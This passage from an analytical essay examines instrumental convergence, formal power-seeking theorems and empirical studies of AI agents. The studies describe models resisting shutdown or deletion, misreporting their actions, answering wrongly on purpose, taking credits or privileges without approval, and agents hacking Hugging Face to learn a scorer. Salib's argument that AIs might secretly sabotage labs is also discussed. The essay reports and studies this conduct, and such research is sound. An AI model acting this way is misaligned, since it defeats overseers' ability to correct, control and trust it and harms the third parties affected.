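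The result depends mostly on choosing the goal at random. Suppose developers train a system to obey a thousand different requests to stop. Its training is consistent with the goal of obeying exactly those thousand requests and refusing all others, but hardly anyone would expect it to learn that goal. Similarly, if a model never had a chance to edit itself during training, its rewards did not directly determine how it would treat such a chance. This is a good reason to be uncertain about what the model would do, but not to conclude that nine out of ten such models would edit themselves.

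### Randomly chosen desires

Thorstad draws on the work of the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also assumes randomly chosen goals but comes to a different conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent that maximises expected utility and whose desires come at random from all possible desires. Before we learn anything about those desires, our expectation of how much the agent values a possible world is the same for every world. The actual value is as likely to be above that expectation by a given amount as below it by the same amount. Learning how much the agent values one world gives us no information about how much it values another.

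Under these conditions, given any two options, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. Suppose it can enhance its own thinking or carry on as it is. Every set of desires that favours enhancement has a mirror image that favours carrying on by the same margin, so the odds that the agent prefers enhancement are no better than even.

Gallow does find some biases. When there are several options, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. Suppose two options each lead to one certain world, and a third is an even gamble between two other worlds. If the agent's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gamble is the best option about 29% of the time, and each of the certain options about 35%. The gamble is best less often because an average of two values is less likely to be extreme than a single value. Gallow thinks cognitive enhancement may leave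 more to chance, since an agent may not be able to foresee what it would choose after becoming more intelligent.

He also finds a bias towards keeping present desires and another towards choices that allow more choices later. The second bias differs from a bias towards survival. In one of his examples, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. Each time it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. A random agent may well prefer roulette, because many more possible plans begin that way.

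Critics replied that Gallow's models contain no action like self-improvement, which puts an agent in a better position to act later. Suppose an agent has 100 complete plans to choose from, and 90 of them begin with an improvement that makes the later steps possible. A random agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. But if each plan is equally likely to be the best, there is a 90% chance that the best plan begins with improvement. Instrumental convergence concerns how likely the agent is to take that first step, so even odds between any two complete plans do not count against it.

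This reply seems right, and the bias Gallow himself describes, towards having more choices later, also supports it. He answered that plans that include an improvement may be less predictable as well as more numerous, and that he didn't know which effect would be stronger. The figure of 90 plans is also an assumption. If improvement only let the agent carry out the same ten plans sooner, plans that include an improvement would not be in the majority.

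Gallow also assumes that an agent's values for different worlds are independent, which isn't true of most goals that people worry about. The pi machine values a world with 1,001 digits slightly more than a world with 1,000, while Gallow's random agent might love one and hate the other. Improvement is useful to the pi machine because its goal ranks all these worlds by their number of digits, and a faster program produces more digits. An agent whose values followed no pattern would have less use for a general improvement.

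### When power-seeking is predictable

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much one can predict while assuming very little about an agent's goals. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries available to it, meaning all the ways it could distribute probability among the possible outcomes. A more powerful agent has a larger set. He assumes the agent maximises expected utility, is not indifferent to everything, and is no more likely to favour one outcome than another.

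If one position offers everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position expands what the agent can achieve in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Suppose there are three outcomes. A weak position lets the agent give its favourite a 50% chance and the other two 25% each, while a strong position lets it give its favourite a 90% chance and the others 5% each. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others wants the strong position and would accept at least a small risk to reach it.

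Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then there may be nothing to predict. Tarsney's proof of this relies on a choice like the following. There are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to 25% and leaves the rest at about 8% each. The better option depends on how easy the agent is to please:

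| Agent | Value of ruling one outcome out | Value of raising one outcome to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An AI might have to choose between a redesign that would make it better at avoiding disasters and one that would make it better at long shots. Knowing that agents tend to want power would not be enough to predict which it would choose.

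An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Suppose an agent values such power at 0.95 and a failed attempt at 0. If its present prospects are worth 0.4, it should try whenever its chance of success is above about 42%. If they are worth 0.9, the chance must be above about 95%. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence could be a useful guide to AI agents with a realistic chance of dominating the world. It may be little help in predicting agents with many strong rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, such as a quiet life.

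He adds that having power, in his sense, need not take anything away from anyone else. If some friends are ordering a pizza and would all accept whatever any one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. They have to compete for power only if they want different things and won't give way. An AI might likewise improve its own reasoning without taking anything from anyone, so even a proof that most agents would improve themselves would not show that the result would be catastrophic.

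### Thorstad's objections and the best replies

Thorstad objects that the theorem of Turner and colleagues concerns agents that avoid shutdown, whereas a catastrophe requires agents that disempower humanity. "Power" in the theorem means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want that in order to help people or save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares fill part of this gap by proving a result about taking resources. But they must assume that the agent cares little about the region where people live, or wants something different for it, and Thorstad thinks this assumption needs defending.

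In another objection, he imagines engineers replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the toy case has 98 of these states and still only two rooms, the agent's favourite outcome is in Dreamland in 98% of the possible preference orders. The theorem would then imply that most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there, giving engineers an easy way to make AI safe. If that sounds absurd because a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then counting states was also a poor way to predict what the agent would do about shutdown.

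The best reply is to count only the differences that goals are likely to be about. An agent that wants digits of pi or shorter waiting lists gets neither in Dreamland, however large it is, so it has a reason to stay out. This seems correct, but it depends on a claim about what real goals are like, and much of the theorem's appeal was that it seemed to need no such claim.

Thorstad also argues that shuffling an agent's goals doesn't help predict what it will do. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. With the two numbers swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more permutations in which he commits a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. An AI that learns its values from reasonably good training may likewise be unlikely to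 end up with most of the shuffled goals.

Krakovna and Kramar face the same objection, because they also shuffle goals, although only within the limits that training sets. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers a better reply, based on what training rewards. A system with a broad, misaligned goal could behave well whenever it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Training would then reward the system and strengthen the goal that had led it to behave well. Once the system recognised that training was over, it would seek power more directly. On this account, dangerous goals might be common among those that training produces, even if they are very rare among all possible goals. But a system that sincerely wanted to help would earn high reward too. The argument therefore gives a reason to distrust good behaviour in training, but it doesn't establish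 how often that behaviour comes from a misaligned goal.

Tarsney suggests that the precise odds may not matter much, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, so his results don't establish that figure. Thorstad expects the chance to be lower, partly because language models can already explain why nobody should pursue a goal at any cost. But Häggström suggests in his reply to Müller and Cannon that a system could understand such reasons without caring about them.

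Thorstad's objections are strong against treating the theorems as forecasts. They are weaker against the more modest claim that an agent will tend to keep its options open if it cares about the long run and has no competing reason to give them up. How many AI systems will fit that description depends on how they are trained, which is outside the scope of the theorems.

### From power to intelligence

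A sound result about power might still not apply to intelligence. In these theorems, power includes anything that widens the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, such as money, allies and staying switched on. An agent could gain all of these without thinking better, as the pi machine does when it rents a processor. The theorems give no general reason to expect an agent to take one route to power rather than another.

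Tarsney connects self-improvement to power most directly. He treats cognitive self-improvement as a way for an agent to extract more information from the evidence it already has. By the reasoning behind Good's theorem, free information never shrinks the agent's set of lotteries. An improvement in judgement can therefore count as a gain in power, but only if it is free and leaves the agent's goals unchanged.

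Small improvements may come close to meeting these conditions. If the hospital's scheduling system could learn to estimate more accurately how long operations take, using almost no extra time or computing power and without breaking any rule, it would have good reason to do so whatever else it valued. A complete redesign would meet neither condition. It might take months and a great deal of computing power, and the successor might not care about waiting lists.

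Such a redesign could still be worth the risk if it could lead to near-absolute power, as it might for Bostrom's agent that could become the first superintelligence. Tarsney's reasoning most strongly supports a prediction of drastic self-improvement in this case. Even then, the agent would have to expect its successor to use that power for the agent's own goals.

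## What AI systems have been observed to pursue

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues tested whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals than models trained on human feedback. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, puts a model in an imagined situation, and a second model judges whether the written answer shows one of six behaviours: evading shutdown, hacking computers, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, or deceiving people. Hacking and copying could be ways to gain capability, but none of the six is an attempt to become more intelligent.

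Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the benchmark's 76 tasks over the course of its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, such as maths and code.

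| Stage of training | Answers showing instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After pairs of answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The share ended at less than half its starting level, whereas it should have kept rising if reinforcement learning steadily taught models to pursue instrumental goals. It also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% after training on the example answers to 22.4% at the end. A program that only checks maths and code may give a model little reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown. The height of the peak is uncertain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at step 200, compared with 88% at the end.

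The wording of the tasks is a bigger problem. One prompt puts the model in charge of a climate conference, calls the conference's success the model's "ultimate goal", and asks for any steps "that humans may not immediately notice". A model that proposes a hidden step is partly following the prompt. Tests in which agents can act and have an honest alternative provide better evidence.

### Computing power and money

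In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models as agents in simulated computer systems. Each of their seven tasks had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cloud service was running short of budget, and the agent could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could get a training job onto scarce processors by using an account with higher priority than its own.

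The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The rate depended heavily on the conditions:

| Condition (210 runs each) | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid a useful shortcut | 1.9% |
| Rules about a useful shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Rules allow a useful shortcut | 8.1% |
| Rules allow a useless shortcut | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid a useful shortcut, and the official route doesn't work | 17.6% |

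When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents almost never took it unless it helped with the task. This suggests that usefulness influenced their choices, as the argument for instrumental convergence predicts. But the behaviour varied by model, with two Gemini models accounting for 57 of the 86 cases and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 for none. When the official route could not save the cloud service, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The credits would have kept the service running but would not have made either model more capable at anything else.

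In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models 2,800 ordinary tasks looking after a Linux computer, and had a judge flag any attempt to gain more resources or control than a task required. After correcting for the judge's mistakes, they found such attempts in 0% to 5.6% of tasks, depending on the model. When they explicitly told a model to acquire privileges and expand its role, the judge flagged every run, so it was able to recognise power-seeking. It may have missed some milder cases, because they told it not to count unnecessary administrator rights where using them was standard practice.

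Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but Azarm and colleagues attribute some of its cases to hallucination. The model could see the names of later tasks, and it sometimes guessed what the next one involved and started it unasked. Someone who saw only its actions might have concluded that it was trying to widen its authority.

An AI agent called ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency while a research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba was training it, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that no prompt had triggered the attempt and that the agent's task did not require it. The team's paper, which Tom's Hardware quotes, calls the episode one of several "instrumental side effects".

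That phrase suggests that the agent planned to use money to reach its goal. But its task didn't require mining, which is no evidence of such a plan and may count against one. The mining also diverted processors from training, which would be an odd choice for an agent trying to become more capable. ROME took computing power without permission, but its reason remains unclear.

### Staying in operation

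An agent that avoids shutdown gains time that it can use to pursue almost any goal. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. As Thorstad recounts, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

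Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown would erase them and make way for a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted harder. The better explanation is that the models had a task to finish and did not understand that the shutdown took priority.

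*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of decisions. A simulated user asked an agent to take a step that would affect the agent itself, such as shutting down, handing its work to a replacement, or giving up access or computing power. Across 15 models and 6,944 conversations, agents resisted in 26.4% of cases, by objecting, stalling, misreporting what they had done or blocking the step. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

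Agents most often resisted requests to give up access or computing power (69%), and all 15 models resisted at least some of these requests. The figure comes from a small number of scenarios that Zhang and colleagues designed to encourage resistance, so it doesn't predict how often agents would refuse in ordinary use. It also concerns capability that the agents already had, so it doesn't show that they would seek more.

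When agents resisted, they cited their own fate in 37% of cases, their task in 30% and other people in 19%. These stated reasons might not be the real causes, but changing the scenarios had effects that roughly matched them. When the user proposed restricting the agent instead of deleting it, resistance citing the agent's own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all conversations, while resistance citing its task stayed at 12%. In another scenario, a user asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. The agent resisted 10% of the time, but 54% of the time when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of some notes.

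### Knowledge of how they are scored

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed mainly to want to learn how the program that scored the test worked. Many were already convinced that their tasks were impossible, so they cared more about getting the scorer to pass them than about finding genuine solutions.

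The investigators based this on the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) also lists less common reasons, including to find solutions to particular tasks and to get shared infrastructure or login credentials. METR adds that the agents were generally inclined to help one another, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

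This counts as seeking capability in the broad sense, which includes knowledge. An agent that understands the scorer can pass tests it would otherwise fail. But what it learns may be useless with a different scorer, and doesn't make the agent better at reasoning. The credentials and infrastructure are closer to what Bostrom had in mind, since they could serve many goals, but most agents did not mainly seek them.

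OpenAI had told the agents to hack the targets in their tasks, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions therefore explain why they were thinking about hacking, but not why they chose this target. Their written reasoning suggests that they chose it because they were trying to get a passing score and thought that knowledge of the scorer would help.

### Competing explanations

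Whether these cases support instrumental convergence depends on why the systems acted as they did. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, distinguishes behaviour that follows from a goal people gave a system from behaviour that arises by chance from its training, prompts and surroundings. The table applies a similar distinction to the cases above.

| What the systems sought | Case | Best-supported reason |
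|---|---|---|
| Credits or processor time for a task | Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Reasoning from an assigned goal |
| Computing power for mining | ROME | Unclear, perhaps a habit from training |
| Time to finish a task | Schlatter and colleagues | An instruction to finish the task |
| Continued access and computing power | Zhang and colleagues | Mixed |
| Knowledge of the scorer | METR | Reasoning from a desire to pass, probably learned in training |

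The models may be playing a role. Their training data includes many stories about machines that fight for survival, and a prompt that resembles such a story may lead a model to continue it. In that case, more dramatic threats should produce more misbehaviour. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found almost no effect when they added existential language to a task. In SysAdmin, a threat of termination went with slightly less power-seeking, a difference of only about seven cases. But Zhang and colleagues found that agents blocked the user's request twice as often when threatened with permanent deletion as with restriction. This could reflect either role-play or a more settled aversion to deletion. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an agent with access to real tools can cause harm even if it is only playing a role.

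Prompts that name one overriding goal raise a different difficulty. If a user tells an agent that nothing matters except the success of a conference, the agent may treat every obstacle as something to remove. This would support a conditional form of instrumental convergence, since the agent would be choosing means that serve its goal, but it would not show that models bring such single-minded goals to ordinary work. The tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues are more useful here because their prompts gave routine tasks and did not mention the shortcut.

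Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, so low rates of misbehaviour could make them look safer than they are. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the cases where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. However, when Zhang and colleagues told agents that they were in a test, resistance fell only from 68% to 60%. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, knowing that they were taking a test gave the agents a reason to investigate the scorer.

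Reward-seeking is therefore the most plausible explanation for that attack. A model that had often earned reward in training by working out what a grader checks might do the same on a new test. This habit would explain why the agents cared about a passing score, and their reasoning would explain how they pursued it. But reward-seeking does not fully explain the attack, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

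In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated self-preservation only "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence was limited, not that the behaviour was unlikely. None of the studies gave strong grounds for applying its results to real use. The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it excludes the Hugging Face attack, which involved a real target and is harder to dismiss as the product of an artificial scenario.

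### Whether any system has improved itself for another goal

None of these cases shows a system improving itself for the sake of an unrelated goal. A clear case would be an agent managing a warehouse that retrained itself, without being told to, because it expected to manage the warehouse better afterwards. AI systems do help build better models, but because engineers assign them the work.

In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, agents took a short knowledge test, and some learned that a high score would lead to their deletion and replacement. These agents gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of cases, compared with 5% when the score had no such consequence. They did not lose any ability by doing this, but it shows that an agent trying to stay in operation may prefer to hide its ability rather than increase it.

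The absence of a clear case is weak evidence that models would never improve themselves. Most of these tests gave them no practical way to do it and little time to benefit. A run in SysAdmin, for example, lasts at most 250 turns. An agent that spent 200 of them improving itself would have to work five times as fast in the remaining 50 to get the same amount done, so even a perfect planner would usually start on the task right away. Azarm and colleagues suggest testing agents on tasks that last days or weeks. The OpenAI agents did work together over several days, but they put much of their effort into learning about the scorer, which was a more direct way to get a passing score than becoming more intelligent.

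## Why an AI might decline to improve itself

An agent with the time and means to improve itself might still refuse, because its successor might not share its goals. Good's remark about selfish machines anticipated part of this problem. Salib developed the problem into a full argument, which he posted online in 2023 and published at greater length in 2024. He accepts the usual reasons for people to fear advanced AI and claims that they apply just as well to an AI considering building something more capable than itself.

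The argument has four steps:

1. A more capable successor may not share the agent's goals, and could then use its greater ability against the agent.
2. Aligning the successor, which means getting it to pursue the agent's goals, is about as hard for an AI as aligning AI is for people.
3. An AI that could improve itself would probably see this, so it has reason to hold back until it can align its successor.
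4. If several AIs wanted to hold back, they could cooperate to do so.

Salib concludes that self-improvement is "somewhat unlikely" even once it becomes possible.

### Why an AI would struggle to align its successor

In Salib's simplest example, a paperclip AI builds a more powerful AI and tells it to collect steel. The new system starts taking apart the computers the paperclip AI runs on. The obvious remedy is to give the successor the same goal. This seems easier for an AI than for people, who can't write down everything they value. The AI may be able to read and copy its objective function, the formula that scored it during training.

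An AI might not benefit from copying its goal formula into a more capable successor. Suppose the formula gives credit only for paperclips that the system itself makes. The successor would get no credit for the original's paperclips, and would be a more capable rival for the same steel. Salib expects goals of this kind to be common, because a system that got credit for every paperclip anyone made would learn very little from its training.

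The agent and its successor could share a single objective function, so that the same paperclips would count towards both agents' objectives. But a system may learn a goal in training that differs from its objective function, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. For example, a CoinRun agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Salib imagines an AI that was trained to make paperclips but came to care about bending metal. It retrains itself on the same objective function, and the successor finds that casting paperclips is faster and comes to care about casting. The successor does better on the objective function, but this is a disaster for the original AI, which wanted bent metal. To prevent this, the AI would have to find its actual goal among the billions of numbers that make up a trained network and make sure the successor shared it. People don't know how to do this,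 and the AI has no obvious advantage over them.

One reader of the forum version suggested that an AI could change itself in small steps and restore a backup if its goals shifted. Salib replied that the changed system would not want to go back, because it would want to protect its new goals. This reply is weaker if the original keeps running and controls the backup. But the original would then be supervising a system more capable than itself, which is the same problem people face with advanced AI.

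### When the gamble is worth taking

A risk that the successor will be unfaithful doesn't settle whether the agent should build it. Suppose the agent achieves 10 without improving. A faithful successor would achieve 100 by the agent's standards, and an unfaithful one 0. If p is the chance of faithfulness, improving has an expected value of 100p, so it pays when p is above 10%. In general, it pays when

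p > (N − U) / (F − U)

where N is the value of not improving, F the value of a faithful successor and U the value of an unfaithful one. The threshold depends heavily on the agent's situation:

| Situation | N | F | U | Chance of faithfulness needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Developers will soon replace the agent | 2 | 100 | 0 | 2% |
| An unfaithful successor would undo earlier work | 10 | 100 | −50 | 40% |
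| Even a faithful successor would be only slightly better | 10 | 12 | 0 | 83% |

Salib mostly treats alignment as a problem that an AI either has or hasn't solved, and expects an AI that sees the danger to wait for a solution. But an AI could see the danger, estimate only a 20% chance that its improved version would stay faithful to its goals, and still improve itself because the possible gain is so large.

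Waiting can still be better than improving immediately. Suppose a year of research would raise the chance of faithfulness from 20% to 90%. Improving now is worth 20 and improving next year is worth 90, so a patient agent waits. But if there is a 90% chance that developers will replace the agent during that year, and replacement is worth 2, waiting is worth only 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 2 = 10.8, and the agent should improve now. The pause that Salib expects therefore requires agents that are fairly confident they won't be replaced soon.

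### Which ability comes first

Salib identifies three abilities that determine what an AI will do: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor. They could emerge in six orders. He rates the danger to people of each, assuming that the AI's goals conflict with theirs:

| Order in which the abilities emerge | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
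| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Holds back until it can align a successor | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Holds back until it has the other two abilities | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks that by far the most likely order is for an AI to become able to see the risk first, then to improve itself, and then to align a more capable successor, because the easier abilities seem to be parts of the harder ones. To see the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have others. To improve itself deliberately, it must also be able to do advanced machine learning research. Aligning a successor is harder still, since most ways of building a more capable system would produce an unaligned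 one, and an AI would probably discover several of those first. Salib sees the same order among people. Most can follow the argument about AI risk, but few can advance the state of AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

He adds that it would be good news if some of the dangerous orders turned out to be likely. In the last two rows, for example, alignment comes before self-improvement. These orders would be likely only if alignment were the easier problem, in which case people, who can already improve AI, should be close to solving it. That is reassuring only if people solve alignment before an AI with bad goals does. In a podcast interview, *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), Salib concedes that a system slightly more intelligent than people might solve it before they do.

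The ranking is weakest in its account of what an AI needs to "see the risk". Salib points out that GPT-4 could explain why an AI should fear a more capable AI. But a model can explain this to a user without having any lasting goal that a successor could act against. Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Salib, remarked that Salib's paper would presumably end up in GPT-5's training data, so the model would learn the argument. However, the model might learn it only as something to write about.

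A system might also improve AI without understanding its own situation, just as a chess engine can play very well without knowing that it is a chess engine. Salib calls this possibility extremely dangerous but doesn't count it as self-improvement, because people would be directing the work.

### Whether AIs could hold back together

Even if every AI would rather not improve itself, each may fear that another will. Salib suggests the situation may resemble a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best to cooperate if the others do and to defect if they don't.

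Using the earlier numbers, suppose two AIs each have a 5% chance of building a faithful successor, so that improving is worth 5 to each. Holding back is worth 10 if the other AI also holds back, but only 2 if the other goes ahead and takes over. Each AI should then do whatever it expects the other to do. An AI that isn't sure should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 37.5% chance that the other will too. If the chance of building a faithful successor were above 10%, both AIs would improve themselves whatever the other did, and if it were below 2%, neither would.

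Salib thinks AIs could reassure each other in ways that people can't. They might show each other their code, though they would have to understand it, which Salib admits may be hard. Exact copies might instead work out each other's plans from their own, without needing to understand any code, but this would not help with rivals from other developers. He also expects few such AIs at first, and the very first would have no others to coordinate with.

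Cooperation among AIs to refrain from self-improvement gets harder as their number grows, because a single AI can break it by improving itself. If each of 100 AIs independently has a 1% chance of doing so, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. An AI that does so is also likely to care little about its successor's goals or to be too confident that it can control them.

Even if AIs declined to improve themselves, people might still build more capable ones, and Salib suggests that AIs might act to stop them. They could corrupt a laboratory's data, add bugs to its code, damage its hardware or produce false results to mislead researchers. He presents this as a way that AIs might save humanity from building a dangerous superintelligence. Existing AIs would also have a selfish reason to do it, since developers tend to stop running a model once they have a better one. But an AI that secretly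 sabotaged its developers would be dangerous even if it never improved itself.

### Gans's economic model

Seven years before Salib's paper, the economist Gans (2017) reached a similar conclusion using a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. The model is a "jungle" economy, in which each agent has a certain strength and can take everything from anyone weaker. If a paperclip AI becomes stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources, it ends up with all of them. But the AI starts with no strength, so it first has to acquire some.

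Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in power. A power-seeking AI would become stronger than the paperclip AI and take its resources, leaving it with no paperclips, so the paperclip AI never switches one on. It does switch on research AIs, which can find better ways to make paperclips but have no strength of their own, so it can withhold resources from them. The research AIs don't build power-seeking AIs either, for the same reason. The paperclip AI can then get resources only through trade, and its existence leaves people no worse off.

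The paperclip AI might try to get round this by building a power-seeking AI whose goal is to hand over whatever power it acquires. Gans replies that such an AI would have to switch itself off, or at least stop, when the job was done. It would carry on if it thought there was any chance that someone still needed it or that it needed more power. This argument resembles Bostrom's example of a machine that never stops checking its 32 paperclips, and it has the same limitation, since a small penalty for continuing could make the AI stop.

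In effect, Gans sets the chance of a faithful successor at zero, which is below any threshold in the table. He accepts that the danger would return if a single AI could gain power while staying committed to its original goal, but he could not say whether such an AI is possible. He called the argument preliminary in a blog post about the paper, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), and published the paper in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026. Salib calls the paper excellent but thinks its assumptions are too strong. His own argument also covers an AI that changes itself, and does not assume that alignment is impossible.

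### Improvements that need not change goals

Several readers of Salib's forum version objected that an AI could become far more capable without changing its goals. It could run on faster processors, add a calculator or a search engine, learn more about the world, or train narrow AIs to serve as "fingers". One reader wrote that if he were a mind running on silicon, he would be comfortable with better hardware but more hesitant about changing his core algorithms.

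Salib has two answers about hardware. First, an AI that wanted much better chips might have to build a factory, which would take many steps in the physical world and give people a chance to notice. Second, a large increase in speed could change an agent's priorities even if its code stayed the same. A simulated human brain running at very high speed would experience the world as almost frozen, and would probably come to solve problems and spend its time very differently from the person it was copied from. He concedes that a slightly faster processor is unlikely to have this effect.

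Salib argues that running many copies of itself would also be risky for an AI, even though the copies would all start with the same goals, because copies whose goals refer to themselves would become rivals and large groups such as companies and governments often act against their members' goals. A reader suggested deleting each copy when it finished its task and preventing copies from making more. This would leave some risk, but an agent under pressure from rivals might well accept it.

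In response to these objections, Salib suggested limiting "self-improvement" to changes that could plausibly alter an agent's goals in unplanned ways. He thinks safer changes are less likely to transform what an AI can do. This narrower definition protects the argument but makes its conclusion much weaker, since we would already expect agents to avoid changes that threaten their goals. It also excludes gains from tools and rented processors, which could leave an AI's goals intact while making it much harder to stop.

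Small gains can also add up. Suppose each step makes an agent 25% more capable and has a 99% chance of preserving its goals. After ten steps, the agent is about nine times as capable and has a 90% chance of having the same goals. That is far better than a single leap with a 20% chance of preserving them. After a hundred steps, however, the chance falls to 37%, so even a careful agent would need to get better at preserving its goals along the way. One reader expected this, because early improvements would make the agent intelligent enough to show that more fundamental changes were safe.

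An agent with a simple, explicit goal also faces less risk that its successor will have a different one. If the pi machine's goal is a few lines of code that count correct digits, it can copy those lines into its successor and check that the successor uses them. Salib limits his claim about hidden goals to current machine learning methods. His argument is strongest for systems like today's, which have no such lines to copy.

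### The Gödel machine

An agent could also refuse any change to itself that it couldn't prove worthwhile. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes such a program, which he first proposed in 2003, in *Gödel Machines*. Its initial code contains a utility function and axioms that describe that function, the hardware and the code itself. The axioms also include whatever its builders know about its environment, as Schmidhuber explains in the survey *2006* (2007). Part of the program searches systematically for a proof that a particular rewrite of its code is useful, and when it finds one, the program carries out the rewrite.

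A rewrite is "useful" here only if making it now is better than continuing to search for another. Suppose the program expects a utility of 100 if it never changes, and finds a rewrite worth 110. If searching further would lead to one worth 115, even after allowing for the extra time, the program can't prove that it should make the first rewrite now. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite the program makes globally optimal.

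The program judges every rewrite by the utility function it has at the time. A pi machine built like this would not turn itself into a machine that looked for prime numbers, because the new machine would produce fewer digits of pi. It could still replace any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, so one change might remove the protection against later, destructive ones. On the website Serious Science, Schmidhuber answers that the proof for the first change must account for the later changes it might lead to.

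A Gödel machine could accept a successor without being certain that it would be faithful. With the payoffs of the basic case, it could do so if it proved that the chance of faithfulness was 20%. But many useful changes may have no proof, or none that the machine could find in time, and Schmidhuber says that it can make only those speed-ups whose value is provable. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. A trained network also has no axioms that state its goals, so it could not begin searching for a proof. The design shows that an agent could in principle improve itself without risking its goals, but it doesn't give current systems a way to do so.

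### Whether an agent has to keep its goals

Salib's argument assumes that agents want to preserve their goals. Bostrom and Omohundro both regard goal preservation as useful for almost any agent, but there are exceptions. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), an agent might change its goals so that it always honoured contracts, because others would then be more willing to make deals with it. It would do this only to serve the goals it already had.

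Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) make a more radical objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality, which concerns only the choice of means to an end, never requires an agent to keep its goals. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays unfinished. She works towards her goal on the first day, and she isn't neglecting it on the second because she no longer has it. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never fails to take a means that her goals require.

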